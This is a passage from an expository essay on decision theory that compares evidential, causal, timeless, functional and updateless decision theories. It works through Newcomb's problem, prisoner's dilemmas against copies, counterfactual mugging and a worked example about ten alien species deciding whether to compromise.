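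Many causal theorists also require an act to be ratifiable, meaning that it is still the best act if you assume you will choose it. Neither city passes this test, although tossing a coin does if Death can't predict the toss. In the two-player game with a 90 per cent similar counterpart, both acts pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the choice among several ratifiable acts as an open problem, and reports a proposal to choose the act that beats its alternative by the larger margin, with each margin calculated on the assumption that you choose that act. If you assume you will cooperate, cooperating has an expected utility of 3.6 and defecting 3, a margin of 0.6. If you assume you will defect, defecting has an expected utility of 3 and cooperating 0.4, a margin of 2.6. The proposal therefore favours defection, even for an agent who is going to cooperate and can expect to do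 better by cooperating. Jack Spencer has objected that the proposal can forbid acts of this kind.

These difficulties don't arise for the ten species. S_0 is 7 ahead at every value of q, so self-prediction can't change the recommendation.

### The case for holding the probability fixed

The best argument for CDT is that S_0 dominates C, so no probabilities are needed to choose between them. Humanity cannot change the number k of other species that compromise, and whatever k is, S_0 yields 7 more than C.

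Schwarz gives a version of this argument for Newcomb's problem by adding a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. The friend would advise you to take both boxes whether or not the million is there, so you can follow the advice without hearing it. Likewise, an adviser who had seen what all nine alien species chose would tell humanity to follow S_0. An evidentialist who chooses C rejects advice that they know any fully informed adviser with their values would give.

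Under EDT, it can also be rational to pay to avoid information. In another of Schwarz's examples, the demon threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless you pay £100,000. An evidentialist should pay, because if they saw the contents they would take both boxes, and people who take both usually find the opaque box empty.

For a causalist, dominance reasoning is safe provided that the acts have no causal influence on the states being compared. It failed for the student in the first section because studying affects whether the student passes, but humanity's choice doesn't affect what the aliens choose. Suppose the nine counterparts all choose alike. The dominance disappears if the two states are described as "they do the same as us" and "they do the opposite", since C is then worth 30 in the first state and 12 in the second, while S_0 is worth 19 and 37. But humanity influences which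 of these states obtains, because whether it matches the aliens depends on its own choice as well as theirs. If the aliens compromise with probability q, the probability of a match is q if humanity compromises and 1 − q if it doesn't. The averages are again 12 + 18q for C and 19 + 18q for S_0.

An evidentialist will reply that dominance applies only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and that the aliens' choices are not. Dominance alone can't answer this, because the two sides disagree about when it applies. The argument for the causal test is that the purpose of a decision is to bring things about. If humanity's compromise is only a sign that the aliens have compromised, humanity gives up 7 for good news about something it could not change.

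Some evidentialists accept equal weights for a different reason. Ellery Eells argued that an agent's beliefs and desires are the common cause of its choice and of the prediction. An agent who already knows those beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from its choice. On this view, if humanity resembles the aliens only in how it reasons, and already knows how it reasons, its final decision is no further evidence about them. But Paul Horwich objected that an agent can know what it believes and wants without knowing how these produce its choice, so the choice may still be informative.

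### "Why aren't you rich?"

The usual objection to CDT is that its followers predictably end up with less. In Soares and Fallenstein's dilemma, two copies who follow CDT get 1 each, while two who cooperate get 2 each. Ten species that follow CDT get 19 each instead of 30. Soares and Fallenstein also give an example without perfect copies, in which an artificial agent's programmers can predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. If the programmers cooperate exactly when they predict that it will, an agent that cooperates gets 1.8 on average and one that defects gets 1.2.

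Causalists reply that these comparisons are between agents who had different opportunities. Schwarz remarks that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but flying business class wouldn't make you rich. Similarly, someone who cooperates with a cooperative copy gets 2 but could have had 3, and someone who defects against a copy that defects gets 1 but would have had 0 by cooperating. In both cases, defecting gives the higher payoff, given what the copy did. Causalists likewise say that in Newcomb's problem with a perfectly reliable prediction, someone who takes one box is certain to get the million but would have got $1,000 more by taking both.

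This reply explains the difference in wealth, but it fits copies less well than air passengers. A passenger's wealth has a separate history from their choice of seat, whereas the copy's choice comes from the same reasoning as the agent's own, so it is odd for the agent to treat a cooperative copy as mere good luck. Soares and Fallenstein object that the copies' actions are logically connected, so one cannot cooperate while the other defects. Yudkowsky makes a related charge, that CDT has agents imagine inconsistent worlds, which is best discussed with his own theory. A causalist can grant that the two actions will match and still deny that either player has any control over the other.

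Causalists can also concede that someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem has a causal reason to become a person who takes one box, if they can do so before the predictor examines them. Weirich suggests that cultivating this disposition may be rational even though taking one box is not.

This concession doesn't help Giles's species. Humanity could bind itself to C centuries in advance and the aliens would never find out, so humanity would lose 7 without causing any gain. Someone who could choose a decision theory for all ten species at once would have a causal reason to reject CDT, since the choice would affect all ten worlds, but no single species can make that choice.

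### An agent that might be a simulation

A causal agent might cooperate after all if it is unsure where it is. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, develop an earlier suggestion about Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by simulating you, then you may be the simulation, and your choice may cause the predictor to fill the box. With equal probabilities of being the simulation and the real person, taking one box is better by

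0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

For a less reliable predictor, the answer depends on how the agent divides its belief among its possible locations. Suppose the predictor simulates you with probability t and otherwise fills the box at random. On one view, halfing, finding yourself facing the problem is no evidence about whether the predictor ran a simulation, so you are the simulation with probability t/2. On the rival view, thirding, you count the expected number of copies of you in each situation, and the probability is t/(1 + t). When t is one half, as in an example by Cooper and colleagues, these probabilities are a quarter and a third, and both favour taking one box. Thirding favours one box whenever t exceeds 0.001, the same threshold as EDT, while halfing requires t to be almost twice as large.

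Thirding gives the evidential answer for the ten species too. Suppose each alien species simulates humanity's deliberation with probability t and copies the result, and otherwise chooses for reasons of its own. Then there are on average 9t simulated humanities for every real one. A real humanity loses 7 by compromising, while a simulated one causes a real alien world to compromise, which is worth 2. Compromise is therefore better if 18t exceeds 7, which matches the evidential condition because t is the dependence d.

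The argument assumes that a simulated agent cares about what happens outside the simulation. Humanity in Giles's story does, because it values distant worlds, but a person in Newcomb's problem who only wants to spend the money might not. The argument also seems to require simulations detailed enough to contain someone deliberating. Giles stipulates that humanity's simulations of alien worlds are too coarse to contain persons, and the aliens' simulations may be no better. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction that isn't a literal simulation, because the prediction behaves exactly as the agent does. This is harder to accept, since the agent would have to believe that it might be a line of reasoning in someone else's mind.

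Even with thirding, CDT may not single out the best policy. Cooper and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the policy that was best in advance is among those a causal agent can endorse, but there may be others. In the game with payoffs of 4, 0 and 3, suppose an agent cares only about the original player's payoff and thinks it equally likely to be the original or an exact copy. It should then cooperate if its probability of cooperating is above 0.375, rather than above 0.75. An agent that is sure it will defect still finds defection best, and gets 3 when a policy of cooperation would have given it 4.

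The method also cannot handle some forms of dependence. The counterpart's probability of cooperating must vary continuously with the agent's own. If a counterpart cooperates only with agents who are certain to cooperate, a tiny change in the agent's policy can cause a large jump in that probability, and Cooper and colleagues prove that in some cases with such jumps no reasonable theory of self-location works. They also have to assume that, once the policies are fixed, actions taken at different times are independent.

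The standard that their agents meet is evidential, because "best in advance" means best given that the predictor's policy varies with the agent's. A purely causal standard would sometimes give another answer. For example, if the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent would plan at any later time to take both boxes. To use the simulation argument, an agent must already have a view about how closely others' choices follow its own, since this determines what probability it should give to being a simulation. CDT excludes d from the probability weights, but the simulation argument brings it back through the agent's uncertainty about whether it is a simulation.

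## Timeless decision theory: agents that run the same computation choose together

A causal agent gives its copy the same probability of cooperating whichever act it considers, even though two identical agents can't make different choices. Eliezer Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory (TDT) to let that probability vary with the act the agent considers. He outlined the theory on LessWrong in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) and set it out at length the following year. He summarized it in one sentence, which says that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it implements, including the output of every other copy or simulation of that computation. For Giles's ten species, q_C is therefore larger than q_S for any species that decides by the same computation as humanity.

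### A node for an unknown answer

TDT starts from causal graphs like the one that Soares and Fallenstein use for CDT, with a node for each variable. In these graphs, if neither of two variables causes the other, and you know everything about their common causes and have seen none of their common effects, then your remaining uncertainty about the two must be uncorrelated. For example, if someone sends copies of a letter to Mars and Venus, you can learn what is in one envelope by opening the other. But if you read the letter before it was copied, you learn nothing more from opening either envelope.

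Yudkowsky's example of two calculators seems to break this rule. Suppose both are set to multiply 678 by 987, and you inspect every circuit before one goes to Mars and the other to Venus. You know their common causes completely, but you haven't done the multiplication. If the calculator on Mars then shows 669,186, you will expect the one on Venus to show the same number, even before a signal could have travelled between them. Your uncertainty about the two displays was correlated, and the graph of physical causes doesn't explain why.

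Yudkowsky adds a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each calculator's display. Your uncertainty about this node is logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what a fixed computation will output. The node behaves much like a hidden physical cause. If two of three slightly unreliable calculators show one answer and the third shows another, you will probably believe the majority and expect a fourth to agree with it.

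An agent that is still deciding is in a similar position, since it may know how it reasons but not yet what it will conclude. So under TDT the agent adds a node for the output of its decision computation and draws an arrow from it to every place where that computation runs, including its own body, any copies of the agent, and any predictor that simulates it. It also takes into account what it knows about the computation's starting state, such as its own desires. It then evaluates each act as in CDT, except that it sets the output node instead of its physical action, and cuts the arrows leading into that node. The consequences it traces therefore include what happens everywhere the computation runs.

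Cutting the incoming arrows prevents a mistake that Yudkowsky describes in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. An agent might have worked out that one option is worth 7 and now be considering another, worth 6. If it could draw any inference from the supposition that it takes the second option, it might reason that it always maximises utility, so the second option must be worth at least 7. With the arrows cut, it can't reason backwards from its choice to how good that choice is.

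Yudkowsky also considers the objection that TDT assumes its conclusion by stipulating that changing one instance of a computation changes the others. He replies that the calculator example requires the extra node whatever one's view of decisions. If you have inspected your own program and the predictor's and still find your act correlated with the prediction, something you haven't observed must connect them, and the computation's unknown output is the obvious candidate. This is a good argument for including the node in the graph, but it doesn't show that an agent should treat its choice as setting that node. A causal decision theorist could accept the whole graph and still treat the choice as an intervention on the physical act, further down.

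### The rule beside its rivals

With U(O) for the utility of an outcome O, the three theories calculate the expected utility of an act A as follows:

EDT: Σ_O P(O | A) U(O)

CDT: Σ_O P(A □→ O) U(O)

TDT: Σ_O P([this computation outputs A] □→ O) U(O)

The box-arrow again means "if this were so, the outcome would be". Yudkowsky observes that EDT and CDT differ only in the probabilities they assign to outcomes, and TDT changes the same term. In TDT, the probability is also conditional on what the agent knows about the rest of the universe. The phrase "this computation" refers to the calculation in which it appears, so Yudkowsky needs a formal device for self-reference to write the rule exactly.

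### How many of the nine must share the computation?

To apply TDT to the ten species, we have to say what computation they might share. Humanity chooses between C and S_0, while species 3 chooses between C and S_3, so two selfish species don't output the same strategy. But because Giles's figures are symmetrical, the species could all run a computation that takes the species' own utility function as an input and returns either "compromise" or "follow your own best strategy". Species that evolved separately may not share such a computation.

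If all nine of the others do, then q_C is 1 and q_S is 0. Compromise wins by 30 to 19.

Suppose instead that only k of the nine share humanity's computation and that humanity's output makes no difference to the rest. By compromising, humanity loses 7 on its own world and gains 2 on each of the k worlds that compromise with it. The net gain is

2k − 7,

so at least four of the nine must share the computation. With three, humanity loses 1 by compromising, and with four it gains 1. If the worlds are drawn at random, each such world is worth only 1.1 on average, and at least seven are needed. Even nine may be too few if the worlds that reason as humanity does tend to be the ones that share its values, because humanity loses 7 each time one of those compromises.

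The species outside the group do better than those inside it. If humanity and four others compromise while the remaining five are selfish, each species that compromises gets 20 and each selfish one gets 29. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, used a similar effect to argue against TDT in the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. In Dai's game, you submit an artificial agent to play a prisoner's dilemma against TDT agents, each of which is equally likely to meet your agent or another TDT agent. Both players get 5 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 6 and the other gets 0. If you submit a CDT agent, the TDT agents still cooperate, because they get 2.5 on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Your agent defects and gets 6. A TDT agent would have got 5, so even someone who follows TDT should submit a CDT agent.

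Yudkowsky replied that he had designed TDT for problems in which others respond to what you decide, whereas the agents in Dai's game respond to how your agent decides. He also suggested that those agents might defect whenever someone submits a CDT agent, refusing to be exploited. That would require a theory of which side gets to commit first when neither can observe the other, which he called an open problem.

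### Not knowing what a counterpart computes

Humanity is unlikely to know k. It can represent its ignorance by adding another node for each counterpart, which records the computation that the counterpart runs. Let s be the probability that this is humanity's own computation, and b the probability that the counterpart compromises if it runs something unrelated. Then

q_C = s + (1 − s)b,

q_S = (1 − s)b,

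and the dependence d is simply s. Compromise is better if s exceeds 7/18. For example, if s is 0.5 and b is 0.4, then q_C is 0.7 and q_S is 0.2, so C is worth 24.6 and S_0 is worth 22.6.

The same method can include other possibilities. If there is also a probability a that the counterpart's computation always outputs the opposite of humanity's, d falls to s − a. If every counterpart runs humanity's computation but carries out the wrong strategy with probability e, then d is 1 − 2e. If humanity makes no such errors itself, compromise is still better as long as e is below about 31 per cent.

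Humanity's choice doesn't affect which computation a counterpart runs, so under TDT s is the same for every option humanity evaluates. But the theory doesn't include a method for estimating s. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he couldn't yet say how to draw the graph when the correlation between computations is uncertain, or when computations reason about one another without simulating each other exactly. He still considered TDT an improvement on CDT, whose defenders, he said, take all their counterfactual probabilities as given.

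### Chewing gum and a shared gene

TDT and EDT both favour cooperating with a copy. Yudkowsky uses a medical example to show how they differ. A gene called CGTA makes people more likely to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, but chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses.

| | With the gene | Without the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Don't chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

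Suppose nine in ten people who chew gum have the gene, compared with one in ten of those who don't. Then about 81 per cent of chewers and about 20 per cent of non-chewers die of abscesses. Someone who used these rates as the conditional probabilities in EDT would avoid gum, even though chewing it lowers the risk for people with or without the gene.

In TDT's graph, arrows run from the gene to the desire for gum and to the abscesses, but no arrow runs from the agent's decision to the gene. Setting the decision therefore leaves the probability of having the gene unchanged. If that probability is one half, the risk of death is 48.5 per cent with gum and 55 per cent without it, so the agent should chew under TDT, as under CDT.

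An evidentialist can avoid the mistake with Ellery Eells's argument that people who already know their own desires learn nothing more about the gene from their choice. Yudkowsky builds the same idea into TDT, in which the agent takes its known desires into account before evaluating its options. He adds that his formulation of the theory doesn't cover agents that can't observe their own utility function. EDT and TDT still disagree if, after the agent has examined itself, a correlation remains that isn't due to a shared computation.

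The ten species could be correlated in either way. For example, some feature of early planets, the same everywhere, might make civilisations either generous or selfish, and humanity might think the two equally likely. Suppose each civilisation compromises with probability 0.9 if the feature favours generosity and 0.1 if it doesn't. If humanity treats its own choice as evidence about this feature, q_C is 0.82 and q_S is 0.18. Under EDT, compromise then has the higher expected utility, about 26.8 against 22.2. Under TDT, both probabilities are 0.5, because humanity's decision has no effect on early planets, and the expected utility of S_0 is higher by 7.

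Now suppose that there is no such feature, but each counterpart has a 64 per cent chance of running humanity's computation and otherwise compromises half the time. The probability that a counterpart compromises is again 0.82 if humanity compromises and 0.18 if it doesn't, but TDT now agrees with EDT that humanity should compromise. Humanity therefore can't work out TDT's probability weights from observed rates of compromise unless it also knows why the choices are correlated.

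### The argument from inconsistent worlds

Yudkowsky argues that CDT makes an agent evaluate its options by imagining worlds that it can see are inconsistent. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that is about to take both boxes may assume that the million is there as often as it is for people in general, although its own decision is strong evidence that the box is empty. It could avoid this error by using a low probability for both acts, as CDT permits, but it would then evaluate taking one box by imagining that a very reliable predictor has almost certainly failed to foresee that choice. When the other agent is an exact copy, a causal agent may have to imagine something impossible. If it expects the copy to defect, it evaluates cooperation by imagining that two identical computations give different outputs, as if the two calculators disagreed about 678 × 987.

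TDT also requires the agent to imagine impossible worlds, which Yudkowsky's summary of the theory calls "(impossible) possible worlds". If humanity's decision computation outputs "compromise", then a world in which it outputs anything else is as impossible as one in which 678 × 987 is 669,187. Yudkowsky defends this by arguing that the agent can't see the impossibility while it is deciding, because it doesn't yet know what its computation will output. In CDT's imagined world, the agent can see the inconsistency from the start.

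The defence works only if the agent doesn't already know what it will decide. Once someone has done the multiplication, 669,187 is as obviously wrong as two calculators that disagree. Likewise, an agent that could work out its decision in advance would see that all but one of TDT's imagined worlds are impossible. CDT's defenders can also reply that a causal agent holds the opaque box's contents fixed only to work out what its act controls, not to predict what it will find. It can fully expect to find the opaque box empty after taking both boxes.

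The argument applies only when the computations are known to be identical. It is logically possible for humanity to compromise while a species that reasons differently doesn't, so humanity can't use the argument to determine how large s is.

### A digit of pi

To use TDT, an agent also has to know when the output of one computation depends on the output of another. Yudkowsky first defined a computation as depending on your decision if supposing that you decide a certain way lets you infer something new about the computation's output. The computer scientist Gary Drescher showed in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) that this definition is too broad.

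Drescher's example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor simulates you to find out whether you would take only one box if you saw the million. It also picks a distant decimal digit of pi and computes whether it is zero. It puts the million in the box if either you would take only one box or the digit is zero, but not both. You know the digit's position but can't compute its value, so you start with a probability of 0.1 that it is zero.

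You look and see the million. If you take one box, you can infer that the digit isn't zero, and if you take both, you can infer that it is. The digit therefore depends on your decision by Yudkowsky's definition. If a zero digit also won you a billion dollars, TDT would recommend taking both boxes, even though nobody can change a digit of pi. In repeated games with random digits, people who would take one box see the million nine times in ten, and people who would take both see it one time in ten, but the digit is zero equally often for both groups.

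Yudkowsky agreed that the theory was unfinished here and suggested two possible repairs. One was to work out which mathematical facts make others true, so that an agent could suppose a different decision without changing pi. The other, which he preferred, was to treat knowledge gained by observation differently. You learned how your decision and the digit are related only by looking into a box whose contents depend on both. If the graph has arrows from both to the contents, supposing a different decision changes the contents but not the digit.

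Drescher doubted that observation and mathematical reasoning could be separated so neatly. Someone who reads the output of an automatic theorem prover learns a mathematical fact by looking at a screen. You could also learn what is in the box without looking inside, if the predictor simulated the universe and told you that its laws and starting conditions mathematically imply that the box contains a million.

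The same difficulty would arise if a reliable informant simulated humanity and species 7 and reported that they will make the same choice. Yudkowsky suggested that your decision controls another agent's only if you can discover the correlation without anyone first computing your decision. Species 7 might be bound to follow S_7 whatever happens, and the informant might just have seen two selfish choices. On Yudkowsky's suggestion, the report gives humanity no reason to compromise, but humanity would have one if it could compare the two decision procedures and prove, without running either, that they must agree. A commenter replied that the source of the correlation doesn't matter, because once the informant has ruled out different choices, only joint cooperation and joint defection remain. This is the evidential view, and it makes d equal to 1 even when the other agent is, in Yudkowsky's phrase,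 "just a piece of paper" with a choice written on it.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed these ideas under the name functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Levinstein and Soares defended FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), published in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Under FDT, an agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. If two agents implement the same function, their outputs match for logical reasons, even in counterfactual situations. This relation is called subjunctive dependence. For ten species that share a decision function, FDT gives the same result as TDT.

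*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares FDT with EDT and CDT. A mechanised causal graph pairs each ordinary variable with a second variable for the mechanism that determines it, which for a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the rule influences both the act and the prediction. An EDT agent treats its act as an observation, which is evidence about its rule and therefore about the prediction. A CDT agent sets the act directly and cuts the arrow from the rule, so the act is no longer evidence about the prediction. An FDT agent sets the rule, which changes both the act and the prediction.

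In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the result also depends on what the graph's arrows represent. If they represent only physical causes, the two players' rules have a common cause in their shared source code, and setting one rule leaves the other unchanged. If they can also represent logical connections, setting one player's rule changes what that code does wherever it runs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe FDT as CDT with two changes, either of which an agent could adopt without the other.

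| What the agent does | Newcomb's problem | Against an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| Learns its act (EDT) | One box | Cooperate |
| Sets its act (CDT) | Both boxes | Defect |
| Sets its rule, with physical arrows only | One box | Defect |
| Sets its rule, with logical arrows (FDT) | One box | Cooperate |

An agent of the third kind would follow S_0 in the ten-species example, because humanity's decision rule has no physical effect on the aliens. Choosing rules instead of acts is therefore not enough to justify compromise, and humanity would also have to accept logical arrows.

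### The objections to FDT

Critics of FDT often begin with cases in which an agent knows that its choice will turn out badly. William MacAskill describes one in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will certainly kill you if you take it, and Right is empty but costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in Left because she predicted that you would take Right. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends Left, because if your decision function output Left, the simulation would almost certainly have output Left too, and there would be no bomb. Judged in advance, a rule of taking Left carries a 10^−24 chance of death, while a rule of taking Right costs $100. Left is therefore the better rule unless dying is worse than losing $10^26. MacAskill replies that you can see the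 bomb, and that someone who knows what each option will bring should choose the better option.

Schwarz makes the same complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory* about a case in which a person can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since the threat has already arrived, but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. The right choice in these cases depends on whether an agent should set aside what it has observed. Humanity has observed nothing about the aliens' choices, so someone could take Right, pay the blackmailer and still think that humanity should compromise with species that share its computation.

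Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares ask the agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. The objection also applies to TDT, and it bears directly on the ten species. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from a false supposition, and everything follows from a contradiction. If the agent's supposition worked the same way, then supposing that humanity's function outputs "compromise" when it doesn't would imply both that the aliens compromise and that they don't. Schwarz adds that an agent who made the supposition while remaining certain of elementary arithmetic would no longer have coherent probabilities. It is also unclear what else should change under the supposition, such as the function's outputs in other problems.

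One reply is that people already reason sensibly about mathematical claims they can't yet settle. A passage discussing Drescher's objection notes that mathematicians believed the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true, and that they saw this as quite different from 2 = 1 implying the theorem. The example shows that such reasoning is possible, but it doesn't give rules for assigning probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main open question for FDT.

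Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, that you are the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which could be true. This works well enough for a predictor who has examined you. It's less clear that supposing humanity to be a different kind of agent would change anything about a species humans have never met.

MacAskill also argues that there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign means the same in both countries, but the same algorithm if the foreign convention is reversed. The choice of interpretation may not matter in this example, since the product of the two numbers determines both displays either way. But MacAskill also worries that, with enough freedom of interpretation, almost any complicated process, perhaps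 even part of the American economy, could count as running your algorithm, and your decision would then seem to control that process too. For the ten species, this would mean that s has no correct value until someone says which interpretations are allowed.

FDT may also exclude too much. A predictor could do better than chance just by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor doesn't run your algorithm, so on the most natural reading FDT recommends taking both boxes, and people who follow it will usually miss the million. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the theory's appeal, because the intuition for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. He also describes a series of cases running from a simple physical cause to a sophisticated predictor, and argues that FDT's advice must change abruptly somewhere in the series.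 If the agent is uncertain which processes share its computation, its probabilities can change gradually along the series, but its choice will still switch at some point, as choices do under any theory that compares expected utilities.

Defenders of FDT often point out that agents who follow it do well in Newcomb's problem and against their own copies. Schwarz answers that this depends on which people one compares. Among those who have already received the blackmailer's threat, people who follow CDT do better. Someone could also reward people for following CDT and punish them for following FDT. A reader of the LessWrong post *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* replied that such cases are unfair tests, because anyone can invent a world that punishes any given theory. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to problems in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does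 or would do.

Another of Schwarz's examples is harder to dismiss in this way. You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having them, and people who follow it have worse lives than people who follow CDT. Nobody here punishes anyone for following a theory. A defender of FDT would have to say that you must accept the misery in order to exist, although you already exist by the time you decide.

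*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the debate as an impasse and proposes treating theories like FDT as advice about which commitments to make. This explains blackmail well, since a known commitment to refuse can deter the threat. But the aliens can't learn of humanity's commitments, so a commitment to compromise could help only if other species reach their own commitments by the same computation. Even then, humanity would still need to estimate s.

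## Updateless decision theory: probabilities fixed before any observation

A TDT agent lets the probability of a counterpart's choice vary with its own choice, but it still updates its probabilities on everything it has observed. Wei Dai removed this updating in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon, so he combined ideas from the LessWrong discussions with a few of his own. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* notes that the post didn't use the name "updateless decision theory" (UDT). People later called its theory UDT 1.0.

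### Dai's algorithm

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, with access to its own source code and to an input string X containing all its memories and sensory data. S must return an output Y. To choose, it must work out what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of some other output.

Choosing output Y for input X has some purely mathematical consequences. Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y and continue from there. The choice also affects programs that never call S but contain a different subroutine that gives the same output as S on all or some inputs. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program, with S running somewhere inside it.

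S may not know which program its universe is, so Dai gives it a list of candidates and a utility function U over the ways they might run. Let E be a complete account of how all of them run. For each possible output Y, the algorithm forms a probability distribution P_Y over these accounts. It then calculates

EU(Y) = Σ_E P_Y(E) U(E)

and returns the output with the highest expected utility.

The formula doesn't determine P_Y. No agent can foresee every logical consequence of its choice, so Dai assumed that S has a "mathematical intuition" module that returns the probabilities. How to handle uncertainty about mathematics was an open problem, and Dai called even the use of expected utility for it a placeholder.

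Tyrrell McAllister, who raised the question of probability weights in the thread about the ten species, wrote a formal statement of UDT in the same year. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) represents the module as a function M(X, Y, E). For each input and output, its values must be non-negative and add up to 1. The formalism does not specify how the module produces these values.

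The weights missing from the ten-species example are sums of these values. To get q_C, humanity would take the distribution for its own choice of C and add up the probabilities of all the accounts in which a given counterpart compromises. It would get q_S in the same way from the distribution for S_0. In Giles's story, a black box supplies the value figures and nobody supplies the probabilities, whereas in Dai's algorithm the programmer writes in the utility function and a black box supplies the probabilities.

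### Conditioning on an output instead of setting it

In TDT, the agent sets the node for its computation's output and follows the arrows that lead out of it. LessWrong's reference page on UDT describes Dai's approach as closer to EDT. The agent treats "S returns Y on input X" as a proposition and conditions on it, so that P_Y(E) is in effect

P(E | S(X) = Y).

The page quotes Nate Soares recalling that Dai was holding out for "evidential-style conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution". Such conditioning requires the agent to have probabilities for its own choices, as EDT does.

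Conditioning removes the need for a graph. The conditional probabilities will include any correlation the module finds between S's output and another program's, but some of these may be correlations that TDT excludes. In the example of a planetary feature that makes civilisations generous or selfish, q_C and q_S were 0.82 and 0.18 under EDT, and both were 0.5 under TDT. Suppose humanity can read its own decision algorithm but hasn't worked out what it returns. Learning that it returns "compromise" would be evidence that the feature favours generosity, so a module that conditions only on the output gives the EDT values. If the module could already infer from the source code which kind of planet the code came from, the output would add no evidence, and q_C would equal q_S.

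AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, excludes such correlations in another way. In the post's example, which is much like Yudkowsky's chewing gum problem, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. AlephNeil argues that Dai's decision-maker controls the whole source code of S, so a lesion can't have determined part of it in advance, and the agent should ignore the supposed correlation and smoke. One reader praised the summary but felt that reframing the problem to get the correct answer "seems like cheating".

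Conditioning could also lead an agent to infer that an option must be good because the agent only ever chooses good options, a mistake that TDT avoids by cutting arrows. The module can avoid it by substituting Y for each call to S in the world program and working out how the program would then run. This is a reasonable design, but the formula doesn't require it.

### The ten species before any observation

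UDT gives the same weights as TDT if the ten species have observed nothing that distinguishes their situations and know that their algorithms match. The programs differ because each contains its own species' utility function, but they can still be logically equivalent in Dai's sense. Humanity's output then determines the other nine species' outputs, so humanity should compromise.

UDT and TDT also agree if each counterpart has a probability s of running an equivalent algorithm and the module treats all other algorithms as unrelated to humanity's. The dependence d then equals s under both theories, and neither includes a way to find s.

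Real civilisations would remember different histories, and in Dai's algorithm an agent's memories are part of its input. Humanity chooses an output only for its own input. Even if humanity were certain that species 3 ran an equivalent algorithm, the module would still have to estimate how likely that algorithm is to return the same output for species 3's memories.

### Counterfactual mugging

UDT and TDT can disagree once an agent has observed something. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009. Omega, a very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. You see that the coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the money.

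In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai writes this as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. If Omega's prediction is always right, the agent's final balance is as follows.

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay on heads | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Would refuse on heads | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that conditions on having seen heads compares $0 for paying with $100 for refusing, so it refuses. Dai's agent compares $5,050 with $100 and pays. On tails, Omega never asks the agent for money, but the program includes Omega's prediction of what S would return on heads, so the outcome still depends on S's output. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) similarly describes the decision as logically affecting both universes, which keep equal weight even when you know which one you are in.

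Omega need not be very accurate. Let h be the weight that the agent gives to heads, and let d be the amount by which paying raises the probability that Omega predicts payment. The average gain from paying is

10,000d(1 − h) − 100h.

If h is one half, paying is better whenever d exceeds 0.01. If Omega is equally accurate about agents who pay and agents who refuse, any accuracy above 50.5 per cent is enough.

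A TDT agent can accept that d is close to 1, because Omega's prediction depends on the agent's own computation. But once it has seen heads, it sets h to 1, which makes the first term zero, so the agent keeps its $100. UDT agrees with TDT about how the prediction depends on the choice, but still gives weight to tails after the agent has seen heads. In the ten-species example, humanity has not observed any of the aliens' choices, so this disagreement does not arise unless humanity's discovery of its own values counts as an observation.

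Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* distinguishes updateless theories from TDT with updating by which problems count as fair under each. Under TDT with updating, a fair problem is one in which your payoff depends only on what you do given the inputs you actually received. Under updateless theories, the payoff may also depend on what you would have done given other inputs.

Many people think that an agent who has seen heads should refuse to pay, since tails can no longer happen, even though the same agent may earlier have wanted to promise to pay. LessWrong's page works out when agents following the older theories would make that promise, assuming that Omega predicts by scanning the agent in detail.

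| When someone asks the agent to commit itself | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Agrees | Agrees |
| After the scan, before the agent learns the result of the toss | Refuses | Agrees |
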